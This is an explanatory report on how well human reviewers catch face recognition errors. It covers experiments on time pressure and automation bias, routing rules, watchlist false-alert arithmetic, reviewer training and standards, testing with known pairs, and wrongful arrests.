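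Time pressure also makes people rely more on the software. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 participants two, five or ten seconds to look at each pair of faces before it disappeared. Participants answered on their own first, then saw the system's decision, and they relied on it more when they had less time. A deadline can therefore weaken human review in two ways, because the reviewer sees less and gives more weight to the answer she is supposed to check.

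These experiments give a deployer reason to worry if its queue allows less than about eight seconds per pair, and reason to repeat any test of its reviewers when the workload rises. They don't establish a safe minimum time, because that depends on the photos and the people.

### Faces of other races

People are generally worse at telling apart faces from racial groups they have less experience with (the "other-race effect"). Software can also make more false matches for some groups than for others, as it did in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

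Disparities can multiply when the software and its reviewers both make more mistakes with the same group's faces. In a hypothetical example, the software wrongly flags 100 people from one group and ten from another group of the same size. Reviewers reject 90% of the false matches in the second group but only 80% in the first, whose faces they find harder to compare. That leaves 20 people wrongly flagged in the first group and one in the second. The review has prevented 89 errors but doubled the ratio between the groups, from 10:1 to 20:1. Reviewers with more experience of the first group's faces could reduce that ratio instead.

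The size of the effect in current human review remains uncertain. Edakoth and colleagues recruited volunteers including 349 Black and 250 White people, but they present the results by algorithm and strictness level rather than by race. Howard and colleagues included Black faces in their test and found that labels influenced volunteers of different races in much the same way, but this finding concerns automation bias rather than how well people tell faces apart. A deployer should therefore record its reviewers' errors separately for each group of faces, because the overall error rate could fall while the gap between groups grows.

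### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely far too much on human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, which includes human review. He examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals, and found three approaches. Some documents restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require a person to keep discretion over the decision, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State's law on face recognition is in the last group.

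Green argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches to human review. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every result. People who have discretion often use it badly, accepting wrong advice and overruling good advice. In a study of live face recognition in London, for example, police judged the software's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

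Policies on "meaningful" human involvement usually call for reviewers who can override the system, understand it, and consider all the relevant information. Green describes a problem with each requirement. Many reviewers can already override the system, and they often make its decisions worse. Explanations of how an algorithm works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias can persist even after people are trained and directly instructed to check the output.

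His second objection is that the policies can make governments more willing to use flawed algorithms. Officials who worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or biased may approve it anyway because a person will have the last word, even if that person can't correct its errors. When something goes wrong, the policies also shift blame to the officer who accepted the result, who had little power over the system, and away from the managers who bought it and the vendor who sold it.

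Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He prefers this to handing decisions over to software or banning it.

### How far his argument applies to faces

In the 2026 experiment, even untrained people rejected 79% of the hardest false matches at the strictest level and about 91% at the loosest. If "unable to provide reliable oversight" means that reviewers catch very little, the claim is wrong for careful comparisons of good photos.

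Part of the reason is the kind of decision being reviewed. Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, where software predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't check that prediction at the time, whereas a face match is already either right or wrong, and the reviewer has at least some of the evidence needed to tell. Green also acknowledges an exception in his own field, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

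This reply doesn't answer his objection about false security, because the public can be worse off even when reviewers catch most false matches. Suppose one product makes ten false matches a month and a cheaper one makes 100. An agency chooses the cheaper product because its officers will review every match. If they reject 79% of the false ones, 21 remain, more than twice as many as the better product would have made with no review.

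Whether Green is right about a particular agency therefore depends on whether it would have accepted the software's errors without human reviewers. If so, the reviewers are an additional protection. If not, the agency needs to know how many errors the reviewers catch.

### The case for testing the person too

*A Human in the Loop is Not Enough* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, points out that technology companies recommend human oversight of face recognition with little evidence that it makes the results fairer. Its examples include principles published by Amazon and by Microsoft itself. The paper warns that a reviewer could even make the results less fair because of the other-race effect. It concludes that nobody can predict the effect of adding a reviewer without running an experiment.

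In their main example of a human in the loop, a camera at the entrance to a building admits anyone it matches with a stored photo, and an employee steps in only when it finds no match. If the company tested the employee's accuracy, it would therefore learn nothing about the impostors the camera lets in.

Ideally, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues would study a system in real use for a long time, but this is expensive and could harm the people who pass through it. They recommend starting with simulations, and describe four ways in which these can mislead:

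- Researchers often use photos of celebrities or politicians, which are unlike the pictures from a camera above a door.
- The participants are usually students or people recruited online, who may differ from the real reviewers in age, training and motivation.
- Participants don't risk their jobs or their safety if they make a mistake.
- The experimenters have to invent the reviewer's screen, because few real ones are public.

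The face-matching experiments share several of these weaknesses. Howard and colleagues used a paper questionnaire with coloured pages, and Carragher and Hancock paid online participants £2.50 each. Their percentages show which conditions help or hinder reviewers, but a bank can't use those figures to predict how many false matches its own staff will accept.

The design of the review screen may affect reviewers more than a buyer would expect. Carragher and Hancock found no reliable effect from adding a similarity score, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that, in their own research, even minor changes to the display altered participants' behavior. A vendor that redesigns its review screen could therefore change its customers' error rates without changing the algorithm.

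## Deciding which results go to a reviewer

Reviewers can only catch errors in the results they see. A deployer that can't have someone check every result needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. It can have people review every match, only results with uncertain scores, a random sample, or every result that would harm someone.

### Four rules at one bank

The figures in this example are invented. A bank makes 100,000 selfie checks a month, 1,000 of them on thieves with stolen identity cards. The software accepts 98,000 of the 99,000 genuine customers and 40 of the thieves. Thirty of those 40 thieves score just above the threshold for acceptance, as do 1,000 genuine customers. The other ten look so much like the cards' owners that they score as high as most genuine customers. Each review takes 30 seconds.

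| Rule | Reviews a month | Hours of work | Accepted thieves seen (of 40) | Wrongly refused customers seen (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every match | 98,040 | 817 | 40 | 0 |
| Matches just above the threshold | 1,030 | 9 | 30 | 0 |
| A random 1% of all results | 1,000 | 8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Every refusal, and every match that leads to a loan | 6,960 | 58 | 20 | 1,000 |

"Seen" means only that the case reaches a reviewer, who may still get it wrong.

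Of these rules, only reviewing every match sends all 40 thieves to a reviewer. It takes about 20 hours of work per thief and exposes 98,000 genuine customers to the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers rejected 1% of those customers, they would turn away 980 people to catch at most 40 thieves.

Reviewing uncertain scores takes far less time per thief caught, finding about three thieves per hour of review, but reviewers never see the ten best lookalikes. The bank could also extend the rule to scores just below the threshold, so that reviewers see some of the genuine customers whom the software narrowly refused.

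Reviewing a random sample prevents almost nothing, because the sample misses 99% of the thieves. It is useful for estimating how often the software is wrong, including at scores that nobody would otherwise check. But 1,000 results a month is a small sample even for that here, because most months it would contain no accepted thief. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the software rarely accepts them.

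The last row uses one version of the harm rule and assumes that 5,000 of the accepted applications include a loan, 20 of them made by thieves. Deciding whose harm counts is difficult. A refused customer is present and will probably complain, but an accepted thief harms the owner of the stolen card, who doesn't know the check took place. If the bank counted that harm for every account, it would have to review all 100,000 results. A police force with a watchlist doesn't have this choice, because any alert could lead officers to stop someone, so the harm rule requires it to review every match.

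### Amazon's Augmented AI

Amazon's Augmented AI (A2I) service sends a system's results to people for review and collects their answers. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, customers can send reviewers only the predictions that fall below a chosen confidence threshold, or a randomly sampled percentage of predictions. AWS suggests random sampling for regular audits of accuracy.

Amazon closed A2I to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Custom Task Types*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Services in Sunset* doesn't list A2I among the products with a shutdown date.

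The closure matters less for face matching than it seems, because companies would have had to write their own routing rule even with A2I. A2I's built-in link to Rekognition covers only the screening of images for unsafe content, according to AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI*. A customer who wants people to review face matches has to set up a "custom task", which has no score conditions. The customer's own software decides which results to send, and a person reviews every result it sends. A company without A2I still has to find another review interface and queue.

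Developers of face matching products should be wary of sending only low-scoring results to a reviewer. That rule works when most errors have low confidence scores, which is plausible for content screening, where a middling score often means an ambiguous picture. In face matching, two strangers who look very alike can score far above the match threshold, so the rule would not send that false match to a reviewer.

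The thresholds in the 2026 experiment by Edakoth and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many false matches get through when people review only the lower-scoring matches. Suppose a deployer sets its match threshold at the level that lets through one in 10,000 comparisons between different people. Reviewers check the matches that score below the stricter one-in-100,000 threshold, and the rest take effect automatically. A million comparisons between different people then produce 100 false matches, of which 90 go to reviewers and ten don't. Reviewers accept about nine of the 90, so about 19 false matches survive, more than half of them unreviewed. Reviewing all 100 would leave about 11.

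However, reviewing only the low scores saves a great deal of labour. All four algorithms in that experiment recognised at least 99% of true pairs at every threshold tested. On photos as good as those, no more than one genuine customer in 100 would score low enough to need a review. A bank might reasonably accept this trade-off for small accounts if it also reviews a sample of the high scores, and it might ask for a second document before lending anyone money. The rule would work poorly for a watchlist, because the closest matches to a suspect are the ones that most need review.

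### A watchlist example

If a shopping centre compares its 10,000 daily visitors with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, it makes 10 million comparisons a day. Even a false match rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 100 false alerts. If ten of the visitors are on the watchlist and the software finds nine of them, only nine of the roughly 109 alerts, or 8%, would be correct.

Now a reviewer checks every alert. Untrained people in the 2026 experiment accepted 21% of false matches at the strictest level and 67% of true pairs. Applying those rates gives:

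| | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| After review | 21 | 6 | 22% |

Human review has spared 79 people an approach by a guard. But guards still approach 27 people a day, 21 of them wrongly, and the centre has lost three of its nine correct matches.

Reviewers would probably miss fewer than three of the nine listed people, because the 67% comes from unusually hard true pairs. But even if they recognised all nine and still accepted 21 false alerts, only 30% of the accepted alerts would be right. The centre's problem is the number of false alerts reaching its reviewers, which it could reduce with a stricter threshold or a shorter list.

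The centre could also truthfully report a false alert rate of 1%, because 100 of its 10,000 visitors triggered a false alert. London's Metropolitan Police calculates its rate the same way, and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives that rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. A reviewer, however, needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 92% at the shopping centre.

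### What real watchlists produce

Police results can look much better than this. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each use of live facial recognition in London. The 21 deployments in January produced 200 alerts from about 307,000 faces, and the force classed only two as false. The watchlist held about 17,000 people, so the software made roughly 5 billion comparisons. At the shopping centre's false match rate, it would have raised some 52,000 false alerts. The record doesn't show how many listed people walked past without triggering an alert, a number that rises with a stricter threshold.

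A system with a low false match rate can still produce mostly wrong alerts. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Measured per face, that false alert rate is at least as good as the Metropolitan Police's in its January deployments, where almost every alert was right. The most likely reason the stations had no correct alerts is that few or no people on the watchlist passed the cameras, although the software may also have missed some.

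A deployer should therefore estimate how many listed people are likely to appear before it decides how to review alerts. If the number is close to zero, the deployer should tell reviewers to expect nearly every alert to be false.

### Does a strict threshold weaken human review?

Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter thresholds make the remaining false matches harder for people to detect, and that this increases the risk in areas such as law enforcement. But for a fixed number of comparisons, it would be a mistake for a deployer to loosen its threshold to help its reviewers.

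In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches. A rate of one in 10,000 produces 100, and one in 100,000 produces ten. Raising the threshold only removes matches, so of the 1,000 false matches, 900 pass only the lowest threshold, 90 pass only the lowest two, and ten pass all three.

The published acceptance rates are 8.5% for the loosest level and 21% for the strictest. The middle rate follows from rearranging the formula for d′, which was 1.70 at that level, with the z-score of 0.44 for true pairs accepted:

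z(false matches accepted) = 0.44 − 1.70 = −1.26

On a bell curve, about 10.4% of cases lie below −1.26, so reviewers accepted about 10% of the false matches at the middle level.

| Group of false matches | Number per million comparisons | Share accepted | Number surviving review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the one-in-1,000 threshold only | 900 | 8.5% | 76.5 |
| Also pass the one-in-10,000 threshold | 90 | 10.4% | 9.4 |
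| Also pass the one-in-100,000 threshold | 10 | 21% | 2.1 |

With the loosest threshold, all three groups reach the reviewer, and reviewers accept about 88 false matches. They accept between 11 and 12 with the middle threshold and about two with the strictest. From the loosest threshold to the strictest, the share of false matches that reviewers accept rises from 8.8% to 21%, so each reviewer looks worse, but the number of people wrongly matched falls by a factor of about 40.

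These totals are approximate, because the experiment used the hardest pairs at each level and none that would pass the one-in-a-million threshold.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rates. A reviewer who accepted every match at the strictest threshold would let through ten false matches, which is still far fewer than 88.

Raising the threshold also makes the system miss more true matches. The increase was tiny with the experiment's good photos, but it can be substantial with street cameras. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 45 to 60 meant about seven fewer correct recognitions for every 100 times a person on the watchlist walked past, and reviewers can't recover those missed matches.

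The researchers' warning also applies to the total in one common situation, when a deployer raises the threshold because its database has grown. A search of 1,000 faces at a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces one false match on average, and so does a search of 100,000 faces at one in 100,000. But the false matches from the larger database are closer lookalikes, and reviewers would accept about 21% of them, compared with about 9% from the smaller one. In its service card for face matching, AWS likewise advises more care with larger collections because they are more likely to contain people who look alike. A police force that moves from a local database to a national one therefore shouldn't assume that a higher threshold will keep its human review as effective as before.

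### Alerts per hour and seconds per decision

Multiplying the number of alerts per hour by the seconds each decision takes gives an estimate of the workload. The shopping centre's 109 alerts over a ten-hour day come to about 11 an hour. At 30 seconds each, they take five and a half minutes of reviewer time per hour, or 11 minutes if two people have to check each alert separately.

The Metropolitan Police had fewer alerts, averaging about two an hour in its January deployments, though there were 18 in under two and a half hours in Croydon on 16 April. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner examined a 2024 trial in 25 supermarkets that produced 1,742 alerts in seven months. That is roughly one per shop every three days, which is few enough for reviewers to check them all.

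Reviewers can still make mistakes when their workload is light. Of the supermarkets' alerts, 1,208 were confirmed matches. RNZ (2025) reported that staff also approached nine people they had misidentified and asked two of them to leave. The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error.

The average number of alerts also doesn't show how long each one waits. Suppose alerts arrive at random moments and one reviewer spends exactly 30 seconds on each. At 60 alerts an hour, she is busy half the time and an alert waits 15 seconds on average. At 108 an hour, she is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is two and a quarter minutes, long enough for a visitor walking at normal speed to cover about 190 metres. A deployer that watches a live camera therefore needs enough reviewers for its busiest quarter of an hour, even though they will have little to do for much of the day. A bank can staff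 for the average because its applications can wait overnight.

When reviewers fall behind, managers will be tempted to ask them to go faster. This saves money at the expense of the safeguard, because people under time pressure make more mistakes and rely more on the software. There are better options:

- Add reviewers, which costs only wages.
- Shorten the watchlist. Removing half the names roughly halves the false alerts, and if the deployer removes the least serious cases, it loses the finds that matter least.
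- Raise the threshold. At a false match rate of one in a million, the shopping centre would have ten false alerts a day instead of 100, but it would find fewer of the people it is looking for.
- Turn off some of the cameras until the queue clears.

Reviewing a sample of matches instead of every match clears the review queue, but results outside the sample then take effect with no human review. A deployer that has promised to check every match would break that promise.

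The deployer also has to decide in advance what happens to a result that nobody reviews in time. The safe default is to take no action against the person. For example, a watchlist alert expires and the visitor walks on, or a bank account stays pending until someone can review it. If the software instead accepts the match after a time limit, it removes human review on the days when there are the most matches to check. Either way, the system should record each result that timed out. Otherwise, a busy day on which reviewers missed half the alerts could look like a quiet day in the monthly figures.

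## Organising and testing the review

Once a deployer has decided which results to send to reviewers, it has to choose and train them, design what they see, and decide what happens when they disagree with the software or with each other. There is good evidence for some of these choices and very little for others, so the deployer should test its arrangement before relying on it.

### Choosing reviewers

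A deployer should test candidate reviewers on pairs of faces before giving them the job, because experience and confidence are poor guides to skill. Some of the passport officers in White and colleagues' 2014 experiment did barely better than guessing. In the later experiment with 160 people and a simulated system, confident participants were not noticeably more accurate than the others.

The *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021) is a draft from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), a NIST-administered US body that drafts forensic standards. It recommends that agencies test people's aptitude before hiring or training them and keep testing them afterwards. A certificate cannot replace these tests, and the International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body for forensic specialists, offers no certification in comparing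 faces. Agencies should also check what a job title requires. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Facial Recognition* policy allows only staff who meet the criteria for a "Facial Reviewer" to run searches, which is reassuring only if those criteria include a test score.

Short tests can mislead. Someone who judges 80% of pairs correctly has roughly a one in five chance of scoring 90% or more on a test of 20 pairs. A deployer that hires the top scorers will therefore hire some people who were just lucky, and should check the scores with a second set of pairs.

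### Which training works

*Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) evaluated four of the courses that agencies use to train reviewers. At the time, most such courses had never been properly tested. The study measured trainees' accuracy before and after each course and compared the change with that of a control group.

| Course | Trainees | Effect on accuracy |
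|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, about an hour each | 60 students | None found |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | None found |
| Three days, face to face | 32 trainees at a UK police service | Small gains, on some tests only |

The agency staff had worked in face comparison for seven years on average. After the half-day course, 93% of them believed they had improved, so trainees' opinions are no evidence that a course works.

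The three-day course taught people to compare faces feature by feature, as forensic examiners do. In another experiment, instructions to focus on particular features also helped beginners. OSAC recommends in a 2024 draft that mentors give trainees continuous feedback on mock cases and then on supervised real ones. This advice is plausible, but Towler and colleagues listed mentoring and deliberate practice among the things researchers still needed to test. OSAC's face specialists also said that research on the validity of training methods was a pressing need (NIST, 2023).

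A short course can teach staff what a similarity score means and how to reject a match, but the deployer shouldn't count attendance as proof that they can recognise faces.

### The FISWG guidelines

The best-known guidance on comparing faces comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG). Its members include more than 50 police and intelligence organisations and businesses, some of which sell face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*. FISWG also supports OSAC's work on standards.

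OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) describes the method, which has up to four steps:

1. Analysis: the reviewer checks whether the images are good enough to compare and which features they show.
2. Comparison: she compares the faces feature by feature, including any scars and marks. For the nose, the standard list covers the root, bridge, tip and nostrils.
3. Evaluation: she weighs the similarities and differences and reaches an opinion.
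4. Verification: a second person reviews her opinion or repeats the analysis.

Reviewers may overlay images only as an aid, and should never rely on measured distances between facial features. They also should not sort features into types such as "round face", because people disagree about the types. Many of the courses that Towler and colleagues examined taught this sorting anyway.

OSAC distinguishes three levels of work. An "assessment" is a quick check, as at a border, often with no record. A "review" is more rigorous and may produce a record, and an "examination" is the most rigorous and often for use in court. Verification is rare in assessments, optional in reviews and recommended in examinations. A deployer that claims to follow FISWG or OSAC guidance should say which level it means, because a guard's quick look at two photos could count as an assessment.

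OSAC bases its preference for this method mainly on practitioners' collective experience, though it also cites some research. FISWG's training guidelines cite no studies showing that the recommended training works. Edakoth and colleagues add that FISWG treats review as separate from the algorithm and concentrates on procedure. A deployer can follow the guidelines fully and still not know how many of its software's false matches its reviewers miss.

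### What reviewers see, and when

Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the system's answer. Howard and colleagues found that a "same person" label makes people more likely to accept a false match. Judging first doesn't remove the system's influence, since participants in Hua and colleagues' study judged first and still relied on the system when they could revise their answers. The review software should therefore lock the first answer and record any later change separately.

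Reviewers who see only reported matches know that the software judged every pair to be a match. A deployer can hide the software's answer by mixing in pairs that it narrowly rejected. For the shopping centre with 109 alerts a day, adding one such pair per alert would add less than an hour of work a day. For a bank with 98,000 matches a month, this would be practical only for a sample.

The evidence on similarity scores is weaker. Carragher and Hancock found no reliable effect from showing them, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat the question as open. Hiding the score until the reviewer has answered is safer, because it has no drawback and the reviewer may mistake the score for a probability. For the same reasons, it is safer to shuffle the faces in a candidate list so that their order doesn't reveal which one the software ranked highest.

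The reviewer also needs the original photographs. The *Model Face Recognition Use Policy* in The Perpetual Line-Up, written by privacy researchers at Georgetown University, allows police to enhance a photo to run a search but requires them to compare the candidates with the original. Otherwise the reviewer might compare details that the editing software added. If the original is too poor to compare, she should be able to say so rather than have to choose between "same" and "different".

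### Records, time and authority

For each pair, the reviewer should rate her certainty on a scale and record which features she relied on and any other evidence she checked. A rating is more useful than a yes or no because the deployer can combine it with other ratings. Written reasons let a colleague or an appeal handler see what she compared, but it's unclear whether writing them makes her more accurate.

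Reviewers' accuracy can start to fall when the time limit is about eight seconds per pair, and a feature-by-feature comparison takes much longer than that. The deployer should time its own reviewers, without a deadline, on pairs whose correct answers are known, then staff the queue to allow that pace.

Reviewers need the authority to reject a match, so the "reject" button should take effect immediately, without a manager's approval. Managers shouldn't set targets for the share of matches that staff accept, because reviewers can meet such a target without looking at the faces.

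### Two reviewers

A second reviewer is most useful when she doesn't know what the first one decided, because people can be swayed by another person's answer as easily as by a computer's. OSAC's definition of verification allows the second examiner to review the first one's opinion, so a deployer that asks only for "verification" may not get independent judgements. The EU's two-person rule for remote identification requires separate checks.

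The deployer also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. The next table uses the rates from the strictest level of Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, with reviewers' errors assumed to be independent.

| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 21% | 67% |
| Two reviewers must both accept | 4% | 45% |
| Two reviewers, and a third decides if they disagree | 11% | 75% |

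Requiring two acceptances prevents the most false matches but rejects more than half of the true ones. Adding a third reviewer improves on a single reviewer on both measures. The gains would be smaller in practice because reviewers make some of the same errors.

A police force should usually require both reviewers to accept a match before acting on it, since a mistake could lead to an arrest. If a bank's reviewers disagree, it could ask the customer for another document. This is better than letting the more senior reviewer decide, because the document provides new evidence.

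### Combining a person's rating with the software's

A reviewer and the software can also disagree. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) investigated when combining a person's judgement with the software's works better than relying on either alone. They reused the answers of 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, who had each seen 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds per pair. Half of the pairs showed the same person. Participants rated each pair from 1 ("sure they are the same person") to 5 ("sure they are different people").

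The researchers ran face recognition software on the same pairs. It gave each pair a distance, which was smaller when the faces were more alike. They converted the distances to the range of the human ratings:

rescaled distance = (distance − smallest distance) ÷ (largest distance − smallest distance) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating

They then averaged the rescaled distance with the person's rating. In this invented example, distances across the whole test range from 0.2 to 1.0, so a distance of 0.5 becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.8 × 4 + 1 = 2.5.

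| Pair | Truth | Distance | Rescaled | Reviewer's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| B | Same | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| C | Different | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| D | Different | 0.9 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.25 |

The software wrongly rates pair C as more alike than pair B, and the reviewer wrongly rates pair D as more alike than pair A. Because their mistakes are different, averaging their ratings puts both same-person pairs (A and B) below both different-person pairs (C and D).

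Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random different-person pair gets a higher number than a random same-person pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. In the example, the software and the reviewer each order three of the four combinations correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. Averaging their numbers gives an AUC of 1.

The software in the study had an AUC of 0.947, higher than most participants'. Averaging a person's judgments with the software's helped most when the two were about equally accurate, and helped less as the gap grew. It improved the results of everyone who was more accurate than the software. People who were less accurate could still improve on the software's result if their AUC was at least 0.855, about 0.092 below the software's. Below that, averaging usually gave a worse result than the software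 alone.

The researchers call this the "proximal accuracy rule": combine two judges only if their accuracy is similar. They compared several ways of applying it:

| Arrangement | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Everyone combined with the software | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| People within 0.092 combined, software alone for the rest | 0.969 | 0.947 |
| People in the best possible pairs, no software | 0.973 | Slightly below 0.947 |
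| People in random pairs, no software | 0.946 | Not given |

Selecting whom to combine with the software raised the average only slightly, from 0.962 to 0.969. The main benefit was avoiding the worst results. When the researchers combined everyone with the software, 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the software alone.

A repeat of the analysis on a second test, with 184 people, 20 difficult pairs and different software, gave a cut-off of 0.188. This is about twice the first test's 0.092, so a deployer can't simply adopt the earlier figure. Combining everyone gave an average of 0.944, below the 0.958 for the software alone, while selective combination gave 0.975.

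The best pairs of people did much better than random pairs, so a deployer that uses double review shouldn't assign partners simply by who is on shift. Phillips and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which averaging two people's separate ratings helped about as much as letting them discuss the faces. Keeping reviewers apart therefore needn't reduce accuracy, and it leaves a record of what each one thought.

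The study has several limits as a guide to human review. The researchers chose each cut-off and measured its benefit on the same answers, which probably overstates the benefit. The software in the main test dates from 2015. Carragher and Hancock used another algorithm on pairs from the same test, and it got every one right, so averaging could not improve on it. The participants also judged all kinds of pairs, whereas a reviewer of reported matches sees only pairs the software has rated as alike. When a reported match is false, the software's rating therefore pulls the average towards the wrong answer.

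Averaging can also override a reviewer's rejection. If the software's rescaled distance is 1.5 and the reviewer answers 4, the average is 2.75, and a system that accepts everything below 3 would confirm the match against her judgement. A deployer that has promised human review should use the average only to trigger extra checks, never to cancel a rejection. If a reviewer is too inaccurate to combine with the software, the deployer should find a better reviewer, because letting the software decide alone would break the promise.

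### A fallback and an appeal

Anyone the system or a reviewer rejects needs another way to prove who they are. At US borders, an official manually checks people whose face match fails, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. A bank could offer a branch visit. The fallback should be as hard for impostors to pass as the original check, or they will fail the face match on purpose to reach it.

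An appeal is for someone who has already had a decision go against them, such as a closed account or a ban from a shop. Someone other than the first reviewer should handle it, form a view before reading the first reviewer's conclusion, and look at evidence beyond the two photographs. The deployer should suspend the decision in the meantime if it can do so safely. The experiments didn't test appeals, so the case for these steps rests mainly on fairness and on what is known about bias in face matching.

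### Testing the review with known pairs

A deployer can test whether its reviewers catch errors by mixing into their queue image pairs for which it already knows the correct answer. Microsoft's Standard requires the company's own teams to test human oversight before release. Buyers who want to specify such a test can consult ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications*, which covers the combined performance of the person and the system.

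The false pairs should come from the algorithm and threshold in use. The deployer, or its vendor, takes photos of people who have agreed to the test, compares each person with all the others, and keeps the pairs of different people that the software reports as matches. Edakoth and colleagues removed twins and used nobody in more than one false pair from the same algorithm at the same test, which prevents reviewers from learning the faces.

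Collecting false matches takes a lot of photos. Comparing photos of 2,000 people with one another gives about 2 million pairs. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, those pairs produce about 20 false matches, and at one in a million they produce about two, so a small deployer will need its vendor's help.

Ready-made tests of reviewers can be too easy. People's sensitivity was between 1.64 and 1.75 on the short versions of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a common test, compared with 1.24 at the strictest level of Edakoth and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment used only the hardest pairs, and a test that did the same would overstate reviewers' ordinary error rate. A deployer should therefore draw false matches at random and report results for the hardest ones separately.

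Reviewers should know that the deployer runs such tests, but not which pairs are tests. The software must stop a test result from opening an account or sending a guard after someone. Test pairs should also be rare, because reviewers who expect errors may look harder than usual. If a team checks 2,000 matches a day and one in 200 is a known false match, it will see 100 known false matches in two working weeks.

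The number of false matches in a test affects how precisely it measures the miss rate. A reviewer who catches all 20 false matches in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%. A team that misses 20 out of 100 probably has a true miss rate between 13% and 29%.

The queue should also include known true pairs, such as photos of the same employee on different days, so that the deployer can measure how often reviewers overrule correct matches. The deployer should count these errors separately from the false matches that reviewers accept. If staff can also overrule the software's refusals, as in a fallback process, the deployer should test this separately with impostors whom the software refused.

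The final step is to compare the software's results with and without reviewers. In an invented example, a bank's software reports 100,000 matches, 100 of them false. Reviewers in the test reject 80% of the false matches and 2% of the true ones.

| Arrangement | False matches accepted | Genuine customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | 0 |
| Software and reviewers | 20 | 1,998 |
| Software alone, stricter threshold | 10 | 1,998 |

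In this example, raising the threshold works better than using reviewers. The bank would refuse the same number of genuine customers, accept half as many false matches, and pay no reviewers. If the stricter threshold had left 60 false matches, the reviewers would be the better choice. Comparing only the first two rows makes the reviewers look useful, but it doesn't show the bank which option is better.

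A pass applies only to the conditions tested, so the deployer should repeat the test whenever it changes the algorithm, threshold, review screen or workload.

### Signs of a nominal review

An auditor often has to judge a review from its records, without test results. Some patterns in the records suggest that reviewers are approving matches without examining them, but each can have an innocent explanation.

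| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept nearly every match | They may be approving by habit | Nearly every match may be true |
| Most decisions take a second or two | That is too short for a careful comparison | The clock may start only when the reviewer opens the decision form |
| There are no recorded reasons | Nobody can tell what the reviewer compared | The form may have no space for them |
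| Many records give identical reasons | The reviewer may be pasting text | The employer may require standard wording |

The first sign is the easiest to misread, because even a perfect reviewer can agree with nearly every match. At the bank in the earlier example, which accepted 98,000 genuine customers and 40 thieves, such a reviewer would agree with 99.96% of matches. An auditor who sees that figure should ask for known false matches to be added to the queue. The reviewer is doing the job if they reject most of these while accepting 99.96% of ordinary matches, but not if they accept nearly all of both.

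## Police cases in which human review failed to stop a false match

By March 2026, US police had wrongly arrested at least nine people after mistaken face recognition results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In the best-documented cases, at least one person compared the faces before the arrest, and sometimes an analyst, a detective and a witness all accepted the wrong man. The evidence from London comes instead from researchers who watched officers decide which live alerts to act on.

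### The known arrests

Other counts are higher or date from other times. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified eight people in January 2025. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing from July, gives a total of 15. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology and represents some of these people, but it names the people and police forces involved, so others can check its list.

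Some cases take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, went to jail in June 2021, but the public didn't learn of her case until April 2026.

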